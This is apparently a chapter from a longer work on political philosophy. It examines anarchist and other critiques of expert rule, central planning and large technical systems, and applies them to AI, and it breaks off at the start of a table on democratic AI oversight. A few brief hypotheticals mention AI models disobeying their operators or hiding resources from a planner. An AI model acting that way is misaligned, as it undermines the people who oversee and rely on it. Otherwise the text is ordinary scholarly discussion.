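Bakunin imagines an academy of the best scientists, who love only the truth and write laws to match the latest discoveries. He calls this a monstrosity because science is always incomplete, so forcing people's lives to fit it would cripple them. He also argues that if people understood the reasons for the laws, they wouldn't need the academy, and if they obeyed without understanding, they would lose the habit of thinking. Finally, he expects power to corrupt the academicians, who would give up science for the work of staying in office and keep everyone else ignorant enough to need them.

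The claim about understanding is too strong, because people can understand why nobody should dump waste in the river and still dump it. A law may therefore need enforcing even when everyone sees the point of it. The claim about corruption doesn't depend on scientists having bad characters, because an academy that could end its critics' careers would always be tempted to do so. Something close to this happened in Soviet biology, although the scientists there didn't rule, and a politician chose which of them to back. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, and in 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy condemned the whole field. Geneticists lost their posts, and a false theory became official doctrine.

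Bakunin adds that science deals with people in general and never with "Peter or James". A doctor may know that a drug helps six patients in ten without knowing whether it will help Peter. AI may weaken this argument because it can use Peter's own records, but individual lives have still been hard to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that 160 research teams had used thousands of facts about families in a large American study to try to predict how their children were doing at age 15. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Newer methods may do better, but part of what happens to a child depends on events that haven't happened yet.

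Two years later, in *Statism and Anarchy*, Bakunin used the argument against Karl Marx, who wanted workers to take over the state. Bakunin guessed that Russia, with 80 million people, had a few hundred serious scientists, and that perhaps 20 or 30 people in all of Europe knew enough to direct a society scientifically. He predicted that a small aristocracy of "real and pseudo-scientists" would rule the workers' state, and that workers who came to govern would stop being workers. The state would run banking, industry, farming and even science, and would divide the population into two armies commanded by state engineers. He expected the rulers to call this arrangement temporary but remain in power.

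Marx copied long extracts from Bakunin's *Statism and Anarchy* into a notebook and wrote replies between them. The notebook appeared in print in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*. Bakunin had asked whether all forty million Germans would be members of the government. Marx replied that they certainly would, because the system would start with self-government in each community. He thought a worker who took office would still be a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council is still a capitalist.

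Bakunin was right on the main point, since Soviet officials became a privileged class and stayed in power for seventy years. He was less accurate about who they would be, because loyalty to the party counted for more than knowledge. In 1928 the government even put dozens of mining engineers and technicians on trial as saboteurs. China came closer to his prediction in 2002, when all nine members of its highest party committee had trained as engineers, though they too had risen through the party.

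### Legible forests

A government of experts might fail even if power corrupted nobody. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott argues that officials can manage a society from the centre only after simplifying it, and that the simplification removes things they turn out to need. He calls the aim of this simplification legibility. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers let an official in the capital see who lives where and what they owe. Such records can also change what they describe. If the law recognises only the owner named in the register, villagers who share a meadow may lose their rights to it.

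Scott's model case is forestry. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to calculate a forest's timber yield. On one sample plot, assistants walked side by side with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and tagged every trunk. They then counted the leftover nails to find how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the wood in a standard tree, and foresters could then estimate the timber in a whole forest from tables. Foresters later made the forests resemble the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting trees of a single species and age, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

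The first crop was a great success, and a crop could take eighty years to mature, so the foresters' problems were slow to appear. Peasants suffered much sooner, because they lost grazing, firewood, food and medicines. In the second crop, many stands grew poorly, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Pests that fed on spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten whole stands. Foresters put up nest boxes and brought in ants and spiders to replace what the old forest had provided naturally.

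The figure, though, compares later spruce crops with earlier ones, not with the mixed forest they replaced. If the mixed forest had yielded 100 units of saleable timber and the first spruce crop 150, a 30 percent fall would leave 105, still slightly more than the mixed forest yielded. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the foresters misunderstood the forest, and that other people suffered for it, than that the state lost money.

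### Villages by order

Scott thinks that simplification leads to the worst catastrophes only when three other conditions are met. The planners must hold a high-modernist ideology, his term for an uncritical faith that science can redesign society from top to bottom. They need an authoritarian state willing to force the design on people. And civil society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war, a revolution or colonial rule. Where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens, the same ambitions can lead to useful reforms.

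Tanzania met all four conditions in the 1970s. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to live in villages, where the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water. He at first insisted that nobody should be forced, but in November 1973 he made living in villages compulsory and set a deadline of the end of 1976. The authorities moved at least five million people, about a third of the population, sometimes by burning their old houses. Officials preferred sites along roads, which were easier for lorries and inspectors to reach but less suitable for crops. Roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming.

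A farmer whose good field was now five kilometres away had to walk more than two hours a day to get there and back, and he couldn't keep animals off the crop at night. Families who had known for generations which patch held water in a dry year had to learn this again on new land. Food production fell, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. Drought was partly to blame, so the villages don't explain the whole shortage. Many people did get schools and clinics, and literacy rose.

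Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that comes only from experience, which the planners had missed. Factories depend on it too. Workers who want to slow production without striking can follow every rule to the letter, because the written rules never describe everything that keeps a factory running. Scott doesn't romanticise such knowledge, which often comes with local monopolies and bullying, and he denies that he is making an anarchist case against the state. He also chose his cases because they were failures, so we can't learn from them how often a scheme that met all four conditions turned out well.

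### Prices as messengers

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in 1945. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains it, no one person ever has all the knowledge a planner would need. That knowledge is spread among millions of people, depends on where they are, and often changes before anyone could report it. Hayek thought prices solve much of the problem. If a tin mine floods, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers around the world use less of it, even if none of them has heard about the flood.

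But Scott rejects Hayek's conclusion. He says markets simplify too, because a price reduces all of a thing's qualities to one number. A timber merchant would have planted the same rows of spruce as the Prussian state, because neither counted the peasants' grazing and medicines, which had no price. People who know a lot but have no money can also have no influence on a market. The knowledge objection therefore applies to anyone who manages other people's lives through a few numbers, including a company with a great deal of AI.

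### When ignorance kills

Bakunin wrote that the masses would be better off without science than governed by scientists. This is hard to accept when lives are at stake. Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the use of drugs that suppress the virus. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005. Mbeki had done roughly what Bakunin recommends. He convened a panel of scientists who disagreed, listened to both sides, and trusted his own judgement about which was sounder, but his decision also bound millions of other people.

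Some political questions, then, have better and worse answers, and some people are much more likely to know the better ones. The philosopher David Estlund accepts both points in *Democratic Authority* (2008) but denies that they give anyone the right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Giving educated citizens extra votes also fails his test, because they may share biases of class or race, or biases nobody has identified yet, that could do more harm than their education does good.

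Estlund's principle depends heavily on which points of view count as reasonable. If people who reject the germ theory of disease count, they can veto the authority of public health officials. If they don't, somebody has to exclude them, probably by relying on experts. Estlund isn't an anarchist either. He defends democracy partly because it tends to reach better decisions than a coin toss, which would also treat everyone equally. Knowledge has some role in his theory, as in Raz's, but can't establish authority alone.

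Experts can also be effective without being in charge. Campaigners in South Africa used medical evidence to sue the government over access to a drug that protects newborn babies from HIV, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to make the drug available in public hospitals. A parliament can also let scientists decide which medicines are safe while keeping the power to replace them. Bakunin rejected all official authority, so he would object to both the court and the parliament, but without some body that could overrule President Mbeki, the doctors could only have kept advising him.

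### What a computer can add up

In the twentieth century, critics of economic planning often said that nobody could do the calculations it required. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. Consumers want 40 tonnes of coal and 100 of steel. Because each industry uses some of the other's output, the economy has to produce more than that: 100 tonnes of coal and 120 of steel. The steelworks uses 60 of the coal and the mine uses 20 of the steel, which leaves what consumers want.

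Economists write the general planning problem as x = Ax + d, where d lists what consumers want, A lists how much of each product is needed to make one unit of every product, and x lists the total output required. When a solution exists, it is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. School algebra is enough to solve this for two products, and computers can now solve much larger versions, so the difficulty of the arithmetic is no longer a good reason to reject planning.

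*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms, and a planner using this method easily beat two kinds of market. On a combined measure of unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 in the main tests, and the markets 0.31 and 0.27. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner had access to the production table, while the firms in the market did not. In a typical run, 41 percent of industries had no firm in them. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The result shows that the software works, but it is very weak evidence about governments.

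### Learning what people know

AI might also help with observation, which mattered more to Hayek than calculation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI shifts control towards the centre in two ways. It can turn knowledge people carried in their heads into data others can use, and it lets the centre process much more of that data. A chain of shops might let each manager choose her own stock because only she knows the neighbourhood. If a model can learn what she knows from her sales and messages, head office no longer needs her judgement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They warn that this could centralise political power further.

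Sceptics reply that some knowledge can't be captured as data. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who forms a single impression of a borrower from dozens of small cues that she couldn't list. But it concedes that a model might reach the same verdicts without having her experience. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and cars now drive themselves, so it is risky to predict that a particular skill can never become data.

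A large firm that plans internally still has competitors, customers who can leave, and market prices for what it buys. A planner for a whole economy would have none of these. Evidence that AI helps head offices is therefore only weak evidence that it could help a government replace markets.

### Lies, aims and practice

In the coal and steel example, suppose the steelworks reports that it needs a full tonne of coal for each tonne of steel, twice the true amount. The computer calculates correctly from this false figure, and the plan now calls for 175 tonnes of coal and 135 of steel. The steelworks receives 135 tonnes of coal but needs only half of it. Its manager keeps the rest as a reserve, which the miners had no need to dig.

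AI could probably catch this lie, since sensors can weigh coal and a model can compare one steelworks with a thousand others. It is harder to find out what a producer could do but hasn't done. A manager who makes 120 tonnes a year but could make 130 may keep quiet, because the planner would then demand 130 every year. Soviet managers often did this. Fernández Salguero tested a system of penalties that made exaggeration unprofitable, but notes that it might not stop other kinds of lie or producers who lie together. *Artificial intelligence and economic planning* also lists planners and programmers among those with incentive problems. A programmer able to change the production table unnoticed could greatly benefit the steelworks.

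More data wouldn't settle what the plan should achieve. Suppose everyone agrees a dam would supply power to a million homes and flood a valley where 3,000 people live. They can know every consequence and still disagree about whether to build it. A planner could ask people how much they care, but the valley's residents and the power company would both have reason to exaggerate. Even honest answers may not produce a decision. In Wolff's example of the conservative, the liberal and the socialist, we know all three rankings exactly, but each option still loses to another in a majority vote. Somebody has to decide how much weight each interest gets, and that is a political decision even if software carries it out.

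The remaining difficulty is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. The AI company Thinking Machines argued this in July 2026, saying that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to those who gained it through their work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026). Cosmos Institute gives the example of cancer doctors, who find out how well an AI tool works by using it on patients. A regulator couldn't have collected that knowledge beforehand, because nobody had it.

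Central AI might deplete the human knowledge it learns from. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who study their own problems also add to general knowledge, and accurate AI advice gives them less reason to study. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly to it, general knowledge eventually disappears, although each person still receives good advice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) finds a similar danger in the workplace, where experienced staff with AI can do without juniors, who then never acquire the skills that only practice teaches. A system that had learned from doctors and then replaced them might do well for a while, like the first spruce crop on the old forest's soil. Both results come from mathematical models, not observations, and an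 AI that did its own research could replace some of what people stopped contributing.

If AI ran the mines and steelworks as well as the plan, much of the knowledge objection would disappear. The machines would learn by doing the work, could share what they learned with every copy, and would have no reason to hide coal from the planner unless their training gave them one. But the planner would still depend on people to tell it what they want and how their lives are going. People whose income, homes and medicine all depend on one ruler have good reason to tell his machines that they are happy, even when they are not. Mao, for example, removed Peng Dehuai from his post for telling him the truth about the famine.

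## Whether large technical systems require hierarchy

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in *On Authority* that if workers overthrew their government and took over their cotton mill, the need to keep it running would be enough to bring authority back, even with no official or expert commanding them. He wrote the essay in 1872, the year Marx's supporters expelled Bakunin from the International, the federation of workers' groups to which Marx and Bakunin both belonged.

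### The mill, the railway and the ship

Engels defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours. This is broader than political authority, because it doesn't require a claimed right to obedience. His example is a cotton mill, where cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread. An engineer looks after the steam engine, mechanics make repairs, and labourers carry material between rooms. They all have to keep the same hours, because the machines run only when the engine does. Questions about materials and methods come up all day, and a delegate or a majority vote has to settle them. In both cases, Engels says, individuals have to give way. He suggests adapting the line over Dante's gate of hell for the factory gate, telling those who enter to leave all autonomy behind.

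Engels argues that a delegate or a committee must have the last word on a railway, because a misunderstanding about times can kill people. On a ship in danger, he says, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person. He concludes that wanting to abolish authority in large-scale industry amounts to wanting to abolish the industry itself and go back to the spinning wheel.

Engels's argument partly confuses physical constraints with authority. He writes of the authority of the steam, but he defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and steam has no will. A farmer who works alone also has to get the hay in before it rains, but the weather has no authority over him.

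The decisions that workers make for one another are harder to explain away. The American social theorist Murray Bookchin, in *Self-Management and the New Technology* (1979), accuses Engels of confusing coordination with command. *H.4 Didn't Engels refute anarchism in his essay "On Authority"?*, part of an online anarchist FAQ, explains that Bakunin used "authority" as shorthand for hierarchy. He objected to decisions imposed from above, not to people keeping to decisions they had made together. Engels had already heard a similar argument from anarchists, who told him that workers give their delegates a commission, not authority. He replied that they thought they could change a thing by changing its name.

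But a delegate whom the workers can dismiss differs from a master in more than name. Engels says a ship in danger needs obedience, and pirate crews in the early eighteenth century had it without a permanent master. They elected their captains, who had absolute command during a chase or a fight. At other times, the crew could vote the captain out.

Engels's argument still applies to workers who lose the vote. If 60 spinners out of 100 choose to start at six, the other 40 must come at six or leave, and leaving is a poor remedy in a town with one mill. Agreement and command therefore differ partly in degree, depending on how easily people can reopen a decision or escape it.

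Kropotkin answered the railway example by arguing that about a hundred companies had built Europe's network piece by piece. They arranged connecting trains and ran carriages on one another's tracks by exchanging letters and proposals, with no central railway authority. However, each company was internally hierarchical, and voluntary agreement sometimes failed. In the United Kingdom, some companies put off fitting automatic brakes to passenger trains until a runaway train killed 80 people near Armagh in 1889, and Parliament then made them compulsory.

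Barcelona's trams are better evidence of what can happen inside an organisation. In July 1936 the tram workers, most of whom belonged to an anarchist union, took over the network and had it running again within days of the street fighting. Most accounts come from sympathisers, and the experiment lasted less than three years, but it shows that workers could run a fairly complicated transport system without the owners.

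### Mumford's two kinds of technology

Engels treats large-scale industry as a condition to which people must adapt. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American historian Lewis Mumford argues that there has long been an alternative. By "technics" he means tools and the way people organise their use. Democratic technics is small in scale, rests mainly on human skill and animal power, and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer even when it uses machines. It can't achieve very much, but it is adaptable and recovers quickly from disaster. Authoritarian technics is powerful but unstable. It began around the fourth millennium BC with the first kings, who organised thousands of people into armies, work gangs and bureaucracies. Mumford describes these as machines made of human parts.

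These human machines broke down when messages failed to arrive or someone in the chain of command was missing. They also depended on people who had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed, like the subjects of La Boétie's tyrant. Mumford thought automation had removed this weakness. He also thought the modern system had no visible ruler at its centre, and that even its managers and scientists were trapped in it. He therefore feared something closer to gradual disempowerment than to a coup.

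Lewis Mumford says people accept the system because it offers them a "magnificent bribe" of food, housing, fast transport, medical care and education, in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly have had before. In return, they must take what the system provides and ask for nothing else.

Mumford's history makes small-scale technology look more democratic than it was. He praises fifth-century Athenian pottery as work that no slave-driver's whip had marked, but some of the city's potters were probably slaves. In the American South, slaves grew cotton with ploughs and hoes. People who use simple tools keep some control over their work, but this may matter little if someone else owns the land or the workers themselves.

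### Illich's speed limit

The social critic Ivan Illich accepts in *Energy and Equity* (1973) that motors improve social conditions up to a certain amount of energy per person. Beyond this threshold, he argues, more energy brings more inequality, and experts and officials take control from everyone else. He puts the threshold for transport at about 15 miles per hour and concludes that a free society would travel no faster than a bicycle.

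Once most people drive, shops and jobs move further apart, and people who used to walk have to buy transport. Illich calls this a radical monopoly, in which an industry becomes the main way of satisfying a need that people used to meet for themselves. Ford would have an ordinary monopoly if it sold every car, but cars have a radical monopoly in any city that nobody can cross on foot, however many companies make them. Illich also gives the example of shoes. Many Latin Americans walked perfectly well barefoot or in sandals until some countries barred people without shoes from schools, jobs and public services.

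Illich also calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car and working to pay for it. The man travelled 7,500 miles in that year, which is less than five miles per hour when the hours of work are included.

By the same calculation, people with higher wages gain more from speed. If a vehicle goes at v miles per hour and costs c dollars a mile, and its user earns w dollars an hour, each mile takes 1/v hours of travel and c/w hours of work, so the effective speed is 1/(1/v + c/w). Suppose a car averages 30 miles per hour and costs 60 cents a mile. Its effective speed is 12 miles per hour for someone earning $12 an hour, and 23 for someone earning $60. A bicycle that averages 10 miles per hour and costs 5 cents a mile has an effective speed of nearly 10 miles per hour for both.

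In this example, the car helps the richer person much more, as Illich says, but it is better than the bicycle for both. The result changes if cars have made journeys longer. The poorer driver loses time overall once shops and jobs are more than 25 percent further away, and the richer driver does once they are more than twice as far. This supports Illich's worry about equality, but it gives no reason to set the limit at 15 miles per hour everywhere, because the threshold depends on wages and prices. Illich did think each community should decide through a political process how much of a radical monopoly to tolerate.

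Ivan Illich applied his speed limit only to passenger transport, but radical monopolies can arise elsewhere, and competition doesn't prevent them. If employers, clinics and courts dealt only with people who had an AI assistant, everyone would need one, even if a hundred companies sold them.

### Bookchin's small factories

Bookchin hoped that technology would shrink without anyone giving up its benefits. In *Towards a Liberatory Technology*, published under the pen name Lewis Herber (1965), he argued that earlier revolutions left most people poor, so they had to go back to work and let a new leisured class run society. Machines that did the work, he thought, would give everybody time to govern.

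He had seen enough automation to think this realistic. At a Ford plant in Cleveland, about 300 workers had once turned castings into engine blocks and engines. Automatic machines later did the job in under 15 minutes while a few people watched the control panels. New cutting and loading machines had reduced mining jobs in areas such as West Virginia to about a third of their 1948 level, while output per miner nearly doubled.

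Bookchin also thought that automated factories could be small enough for local communities to run. A conventional mill for rolling hot steel was nearly half a mile long and produced 300 tons of sheet an hour for a national market. A newer design, the planetary mill, took up much less space and produced 100 tons an hour, which would be plenty for several moderate-sized towns. More versatile machines would let a small plant make many products. For example, a boring mill built for Ford in 1954 could drill holes smaller than a needle's eye or larger than a fist. He admitted that some production would have to stay in centralised plants, and suggested that several communities could share them.

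Steel mills did get smaller, though not with the results he wanted. Electric furnaces now make about 70 percent of American steel, often in mills much smaller than the old complexes. Smaller plants made community ownership easier, but large corporations own most of the furnaces.

By 1979 Bookchin had less faith in machines alone. He agreed with Engels that the factory is a school for obedience, and concluded that workers wouldn't become free merely by electing the managers of the same factory. He preferred community gardens, rooftop solar panels and small windmills, which would let people regain some control over their lives. But he warned that corporations could take over these technologies too, with solar power utilities and satellites.

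### Requiring hierarchy or only fitting it

Engels claims that industry can't run without authority, whereas Bookchin thinks that some machines suit free communities better than others. The political theorist Langdon Winner separates these claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). A technology may require a particular social order, or it may be strongly compatible with that order but also able to work under another. Winner adds that the order may be internal to the technology, such as the discipline inside a mill, or external, such as the government of the country where the mill stands.

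California's tomato harvester shows how a machine can favour one kind of organisation without requiring it. Each harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. At a saving of six dollars a ton, a farm that grew 500 tons a year would take almost 17 years to recover that cost, while a farm that grew 5,000 tons would take 20 months. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to 600. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had also eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner reports no evidence of a plot to drive small farmers out. Ten small farmers could in principle have shared a harvester, provided their crops didn't all ripen in the same week, but large farms didn't need to share.

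Owners sometimes install machines for their social effects. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The castings were worse and more expensive than before, but unskilled men could work the machines, which let McCormick replace the skilled moulders who had organised a union. By the time he abandoned the machines three years later, he had destroyed the union. A manager who says that efficiency requires some arrangement may therefore be wrong, or may have another reason for wanting it.

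A technology can be used by many hierarchical organisations without requiring hierarchy. Winner discusses the business historian Alfred Chandler, who showed that American railroads needed managers to schedule trains and maintain the track over long distances. This is good evidence that small family firms couldn't run the railroads, but Chandler didn't compare the railroads with worker-managed ones. A single non-hierarchical organisation that did the job as safely would disprove the claim that hierarchy is necessary, though it wouldn't show how often such organisations could succeed.

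People also disagree about which results count. An arrangement may be necessary to make steel as cheaply as possible but not to make steel that costs 5 percent more. Winner complains that whenever someone objects to a system on grounds of liberty or equality, its defenders reply that this is no way to run a railway. They are assuming that a small loss of efficiency is never worth accepting for the sake of freedom, which is a moral judgement that engineers have no special ability to make.

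### Nuclear weapons and solar panels

Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires hierarchy is the atom bomb. It is so destructive that whoever has one must keep it under a strict chain of command, where nobody can act on a whim. That chain of command doesn't have to give one person the final say. The United States lets its president order a launch alone, but it could require a second official to agree and still protect the weapons from theft and accident.

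Having nuclear weapons doesn't determine how a country governs itself. Britain, France and North Korea all have them, but only Britain and France hold free elections. Winner worries that habits of secrecy and obedience could spread from the people who manage the weapons to the rest of the state.

Civilian nuclear power could create similar pressure. Winner discusses proposals to fuel reactors with plutonium, which terrorists could steal and make into a bomb. To prevent this, a government might investigate workers' private lives, tap telephones and use informers. Winner cites a legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. A society could choose at the start not to use plutonium, but after a theft it would find it hard to refuse the searches.

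Danger isn't always a reason for central control, however. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a nuclear power station needs strict central procedures, because faults spread too quickly for staff to discuss them. But it also needs operators who can think for themselves, because faults combine in ways that the procedures don't cover. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both needs. His argument counts against both Engels's claim that safety requires obedience and the expectation that self-management would make such a plant safe.

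Solar power passes only the weaker test. A household can put panels on its own roof, understand roughly how they work, and leave them unguarded, which suits a decentralised society. But the Bhadla solar park in India covers about 56 square kilometres, and a dictator could run such a park as easily as a cooperative could. Large Chinese factories also make most of the world's panels, so even a household that generates its own power relies on a very large industry. Winner expected the social effects of renewable energy to depend on how people arranged both the equipment and the institutions around it.

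### What frontier AI requires

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, in secrecy, in guarded buildings and at enormous expense. The secrecy, the guarded buildings and the expense have different causes, although together they make frontier models seem at first to require hierarchy, as the atomic bomb does.

High costs require pooled money but not a single owner. If a training run costs $1 billion, ten million people could pay for it with $100 each. They would need someone to hold the money and a way to choose what to build. Companies can raise money and make decisions more easily, because they can offer investors a share of the profits, and a few large investors can agree faster than ten million members. The cost therefore strongly favours rich organisations, as the price of the tomato harvester did.

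Training itself is more like Engels's mill. Thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, usually at one site, because sending so much data over long distances slows the training. Someone has to set the size of the model, choose the data and decide what to do when equipment fails. A thousand members can't each train the same model in their own way, but they could elect the engineers, approve the plan and replace the engineers afterwards.

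The BigScience project came fairly close to this. About a thousand researchers from many countries took part, and in 2022 they released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. They shared the model and described its training data in detail. But BLOOM was weaker than the best company models even then, and the researchers trained it on a supercomputer owned by the French state. The project shows that building a large model doesn't require a company or secret methods, but it doesn't show that volunteers could keep up with the leading companies.

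Once somebody has trained a model, the technical case for central control is weaker, because the model is a file and, unlike a railway, can be copied. Companies that keep the file to themselves and sell access to it are making a business choice, as open-weight developers show by publishing theirs.

Size also depends on what people want the model for. Bookchin took hope from the way computers had shrunk. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, weighed more than 30 tons, and twenty years later a much faster machine fitted on a desk. In AI, the largest training runs need ever larger sites, while tasks that once needed a data centre later become possible on a good home computer. A community content to stay some way behind the frontier may not need the data centre, but one that needs the strongest model, perhaps to defend itself against somebody else's, can't avoid it so easily.

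Secrecy is most plausibly required when a model could help someone make a weapon that kills millions. A stolen model would be even harder to deal with than stolen plutonium, because the thief could copy it and the police could never be sure they had found every copy. If such a model existed and nobody had a defence against the weapon, the model's holders would have to guard it closely. This would justify hiding the parameters and the dangerous results, but not who gives the model its orders, which customers it serves, or how often it has disobeyed.

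Companies also keep secrets so that competitors can't catch up, and governments do so because they fear other governments. These are choices, but if only one company published everything, it might lose its customers to a rival. A practice that one firm can't safely change alone may look like a technical necessity to its employees, even though all the firms together, or a law that bound them all, could change it.

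Winner observes that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before they have invested money and formed habits around it. For AI, some of that time has passed, because data centres and power lines now exist and their owners want to earn back what they spent.

### Refusing AI or taking it over

Today's anarchists disagree about whether to refuse AI or take it over. The British academic Dan McQuillan, a close ally of theirs, set out a middle position in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that systems which sort people by statistical patterns help institutions shut out those who are already worst off, without anyone having to listen to them. He calls his approach anti-fascist and proposes councils of workers and local people that could stop harmful systems and develop alternatives. In later talks and essays he has argued for "decomputing", or reducing society's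 dependence on large-scale computing, drawing on Illich's idea of convivial tools, which people can use for their own purposes without depending on professionals.

The Greek philosopher Alexandros Schismenos, who published a book on AI in 2025, comes from the tradition of Cornelius Castoriadis. Castoriadis held that a society is autonomous when its members know that they make their own laws and can always question them. By this standard, a community could own its AI system and still lose its autonomy if people began to treat the system's answers as beyond question.

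ziq (2026), in *Generative AI Isn't Your Friend*, rejects AI altogether. The essay, from August, is a reply to anarchists who say that AI is only a tool and that capitalism is the problem. It links to a thread on Reddit's anarchism forum whose title makes just this claim. On that view, workers should take the technology back from its owners and use it for the common good, much as social anarchists have always proposed to do with factories. ziq answers that there is no "people's AI", and that some things don't need democratising and people can simply abandon them.

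The two sides disagree most sharply about models that people download and run at home. Those who would take AI over see such a model as already outside the companies' control. ziq replies that developing it used up electricity, water and badly paid labour, and that running it still depends on the same chips and mines. This is true, but the training is over, and refusing to download the model doesn't undo the damage. ziq's better argument is that free models attract developers, create demand for hardware and lead people towards paid services, so today's users help to bring about the next round of training. The size of this effect matters a great deal, but ziq gives no figures.

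ziq also argues from the purposes for which companies build AI, namely profit, surveillance and control. The origin of a technology doesn't settle what people can do with it. The internet grew out of a network that the American military paid for, and ziq's essay is on it.

The comparison with ordinary tools is more persuasive. A hammer, ziq writes, helps someone hit a nail and doesn't try to become their colleague, therapist, friend and teacher. An AI that fills all these roles is close to Illich's radical monopoly, and new owners wouldn't remove the problem. People in a commune who asked its AI to settle every quarrel might forget how to settle one themselves. Supporters of a takeover could answer that a community could limit the use of a system it controls, whereas a company's customers depend on the company to do so.

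Ignatius (2026), in *Fairy Dust and Toxic Waste*, is also hostile to AI but less certain what to do, and doubts there is any single answer. Ignatius suggests starting with social spaces where people share an understanding of the harms and can build or "strike out" from there.

Refusal has a weakness that neither text resolves. It could threaten La Boétie's tyrant because he needed his subjects, but an army that runs on AI doesn't need the anarchists who refuse to use it. Refusal still has some force while companies depend on engineers, builders and chip workers who could strike, and on towns that can turn down a data centre. That force would fade as AI took over more of the work, so those who favour refusal have reason to act early. So do those who hope to take over the technology, since a strike is one of the few ways workers could do it.

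### What large systems produce

The obvious objection to all these writers is that they undervalue what large systems have given people. A small group of researchers at Oxford showed what penicillin could do, for example, but only large-scale industry could make enough of it. In 1941 the group treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, with almost all the penicillin they had, which came from mould grown in bedpans and other improvised containers. He improved for several days, then the supply ran out and he died. By 1944 American companies were growing the mould in huge tanks, and the Allies had enough penicillin for the soldiers wounded in Normandy.

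Illich's speed limit would also cause deaths if it applied to ambulances. At 15 miles per hour, an ambulance takes 40 minutes to cover ten miles, compared with ten minutes at 60. Giving up industrial civilisation, as some anarchists propose, would be even harder to justify, because millions of people with type 1 diabetes would die without manufactured insulin.

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) dates medicine's success from about 1913, when a patient first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. He thought medicine passed a second turning point in the 1950s, after which it increasingly caused new harm. Later progress in treating childhood leukaemia counts heavily against that date. In the 1960s about one child in ten with the most common form survived for five years, and now about nine in ten do, largely because hospitals pooled their patients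 in large trials and followed common rules.

Mumford replied that he didn't want to belittle these goods, but wanted people to consider what they had given up for them. This is a reasonable reply about cars and televisions, but a weak one about treatment for a child with leukaemia, whose parents would accept almost any such loss. A better reply is that medicine's achievements depended on scale and coordination more than on permanent rulers. The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine involved about 1.8 million American children. It had a director and strict rules, and doctors couldn't decide which children got the real vaccine. But a charity paid for it, largely from small donations, and parents chose whether their children would take part.

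AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It learned from a public archive to which scientists around the world had contributed since 1971, but it was a rich company that had the staff and chips to use the archive so well. DeepMind published the code for one version in 2021, withheld the code for the next in May 2024, and released it to academics six months later, after many scientists had protested. Secrecy was therefore not a technical requirement. But governments used taxes to fund much of the research in the archive, and anarchists have to explain who would pay for it without a state. Donations paid for the polio trial partly because parents widely feared the disease, and few parents worry about the shapes of proteins.

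Engels wrote that he and his opponents "could understand each other" if they asked only that society confine authority to what production makes unavoidable. Chomsky's kind of anarchism, in which every hierarchy has to be justified, comes close to this position. An anarchist of this kind can agree that in an emergency one surgeon has to decide which patient to operate on first, and still ask why the surgeon's employer should own the hospital, or why the nurses have no say in who runs it.

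## Proposals for democratic oversight of advanced AI

Democratic oversight of AI means arrangements by which the public or its representatives can make, inspect, contest and revoke decisions about the technology. Proposals for it take five forms. AI companies could survey the public, or governments could choose citizens by lot to advise them. Legislatures could regulate and inspect the companies, or buy them. Several governments could also agree to hold their companies to the same standard. Few of the proposals provide all four powers.

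| Form | Who chooses the questions | Does the result bind developers? | Who can undo it? | Can the people affected refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company | No | The company | Only by avoiding the product |
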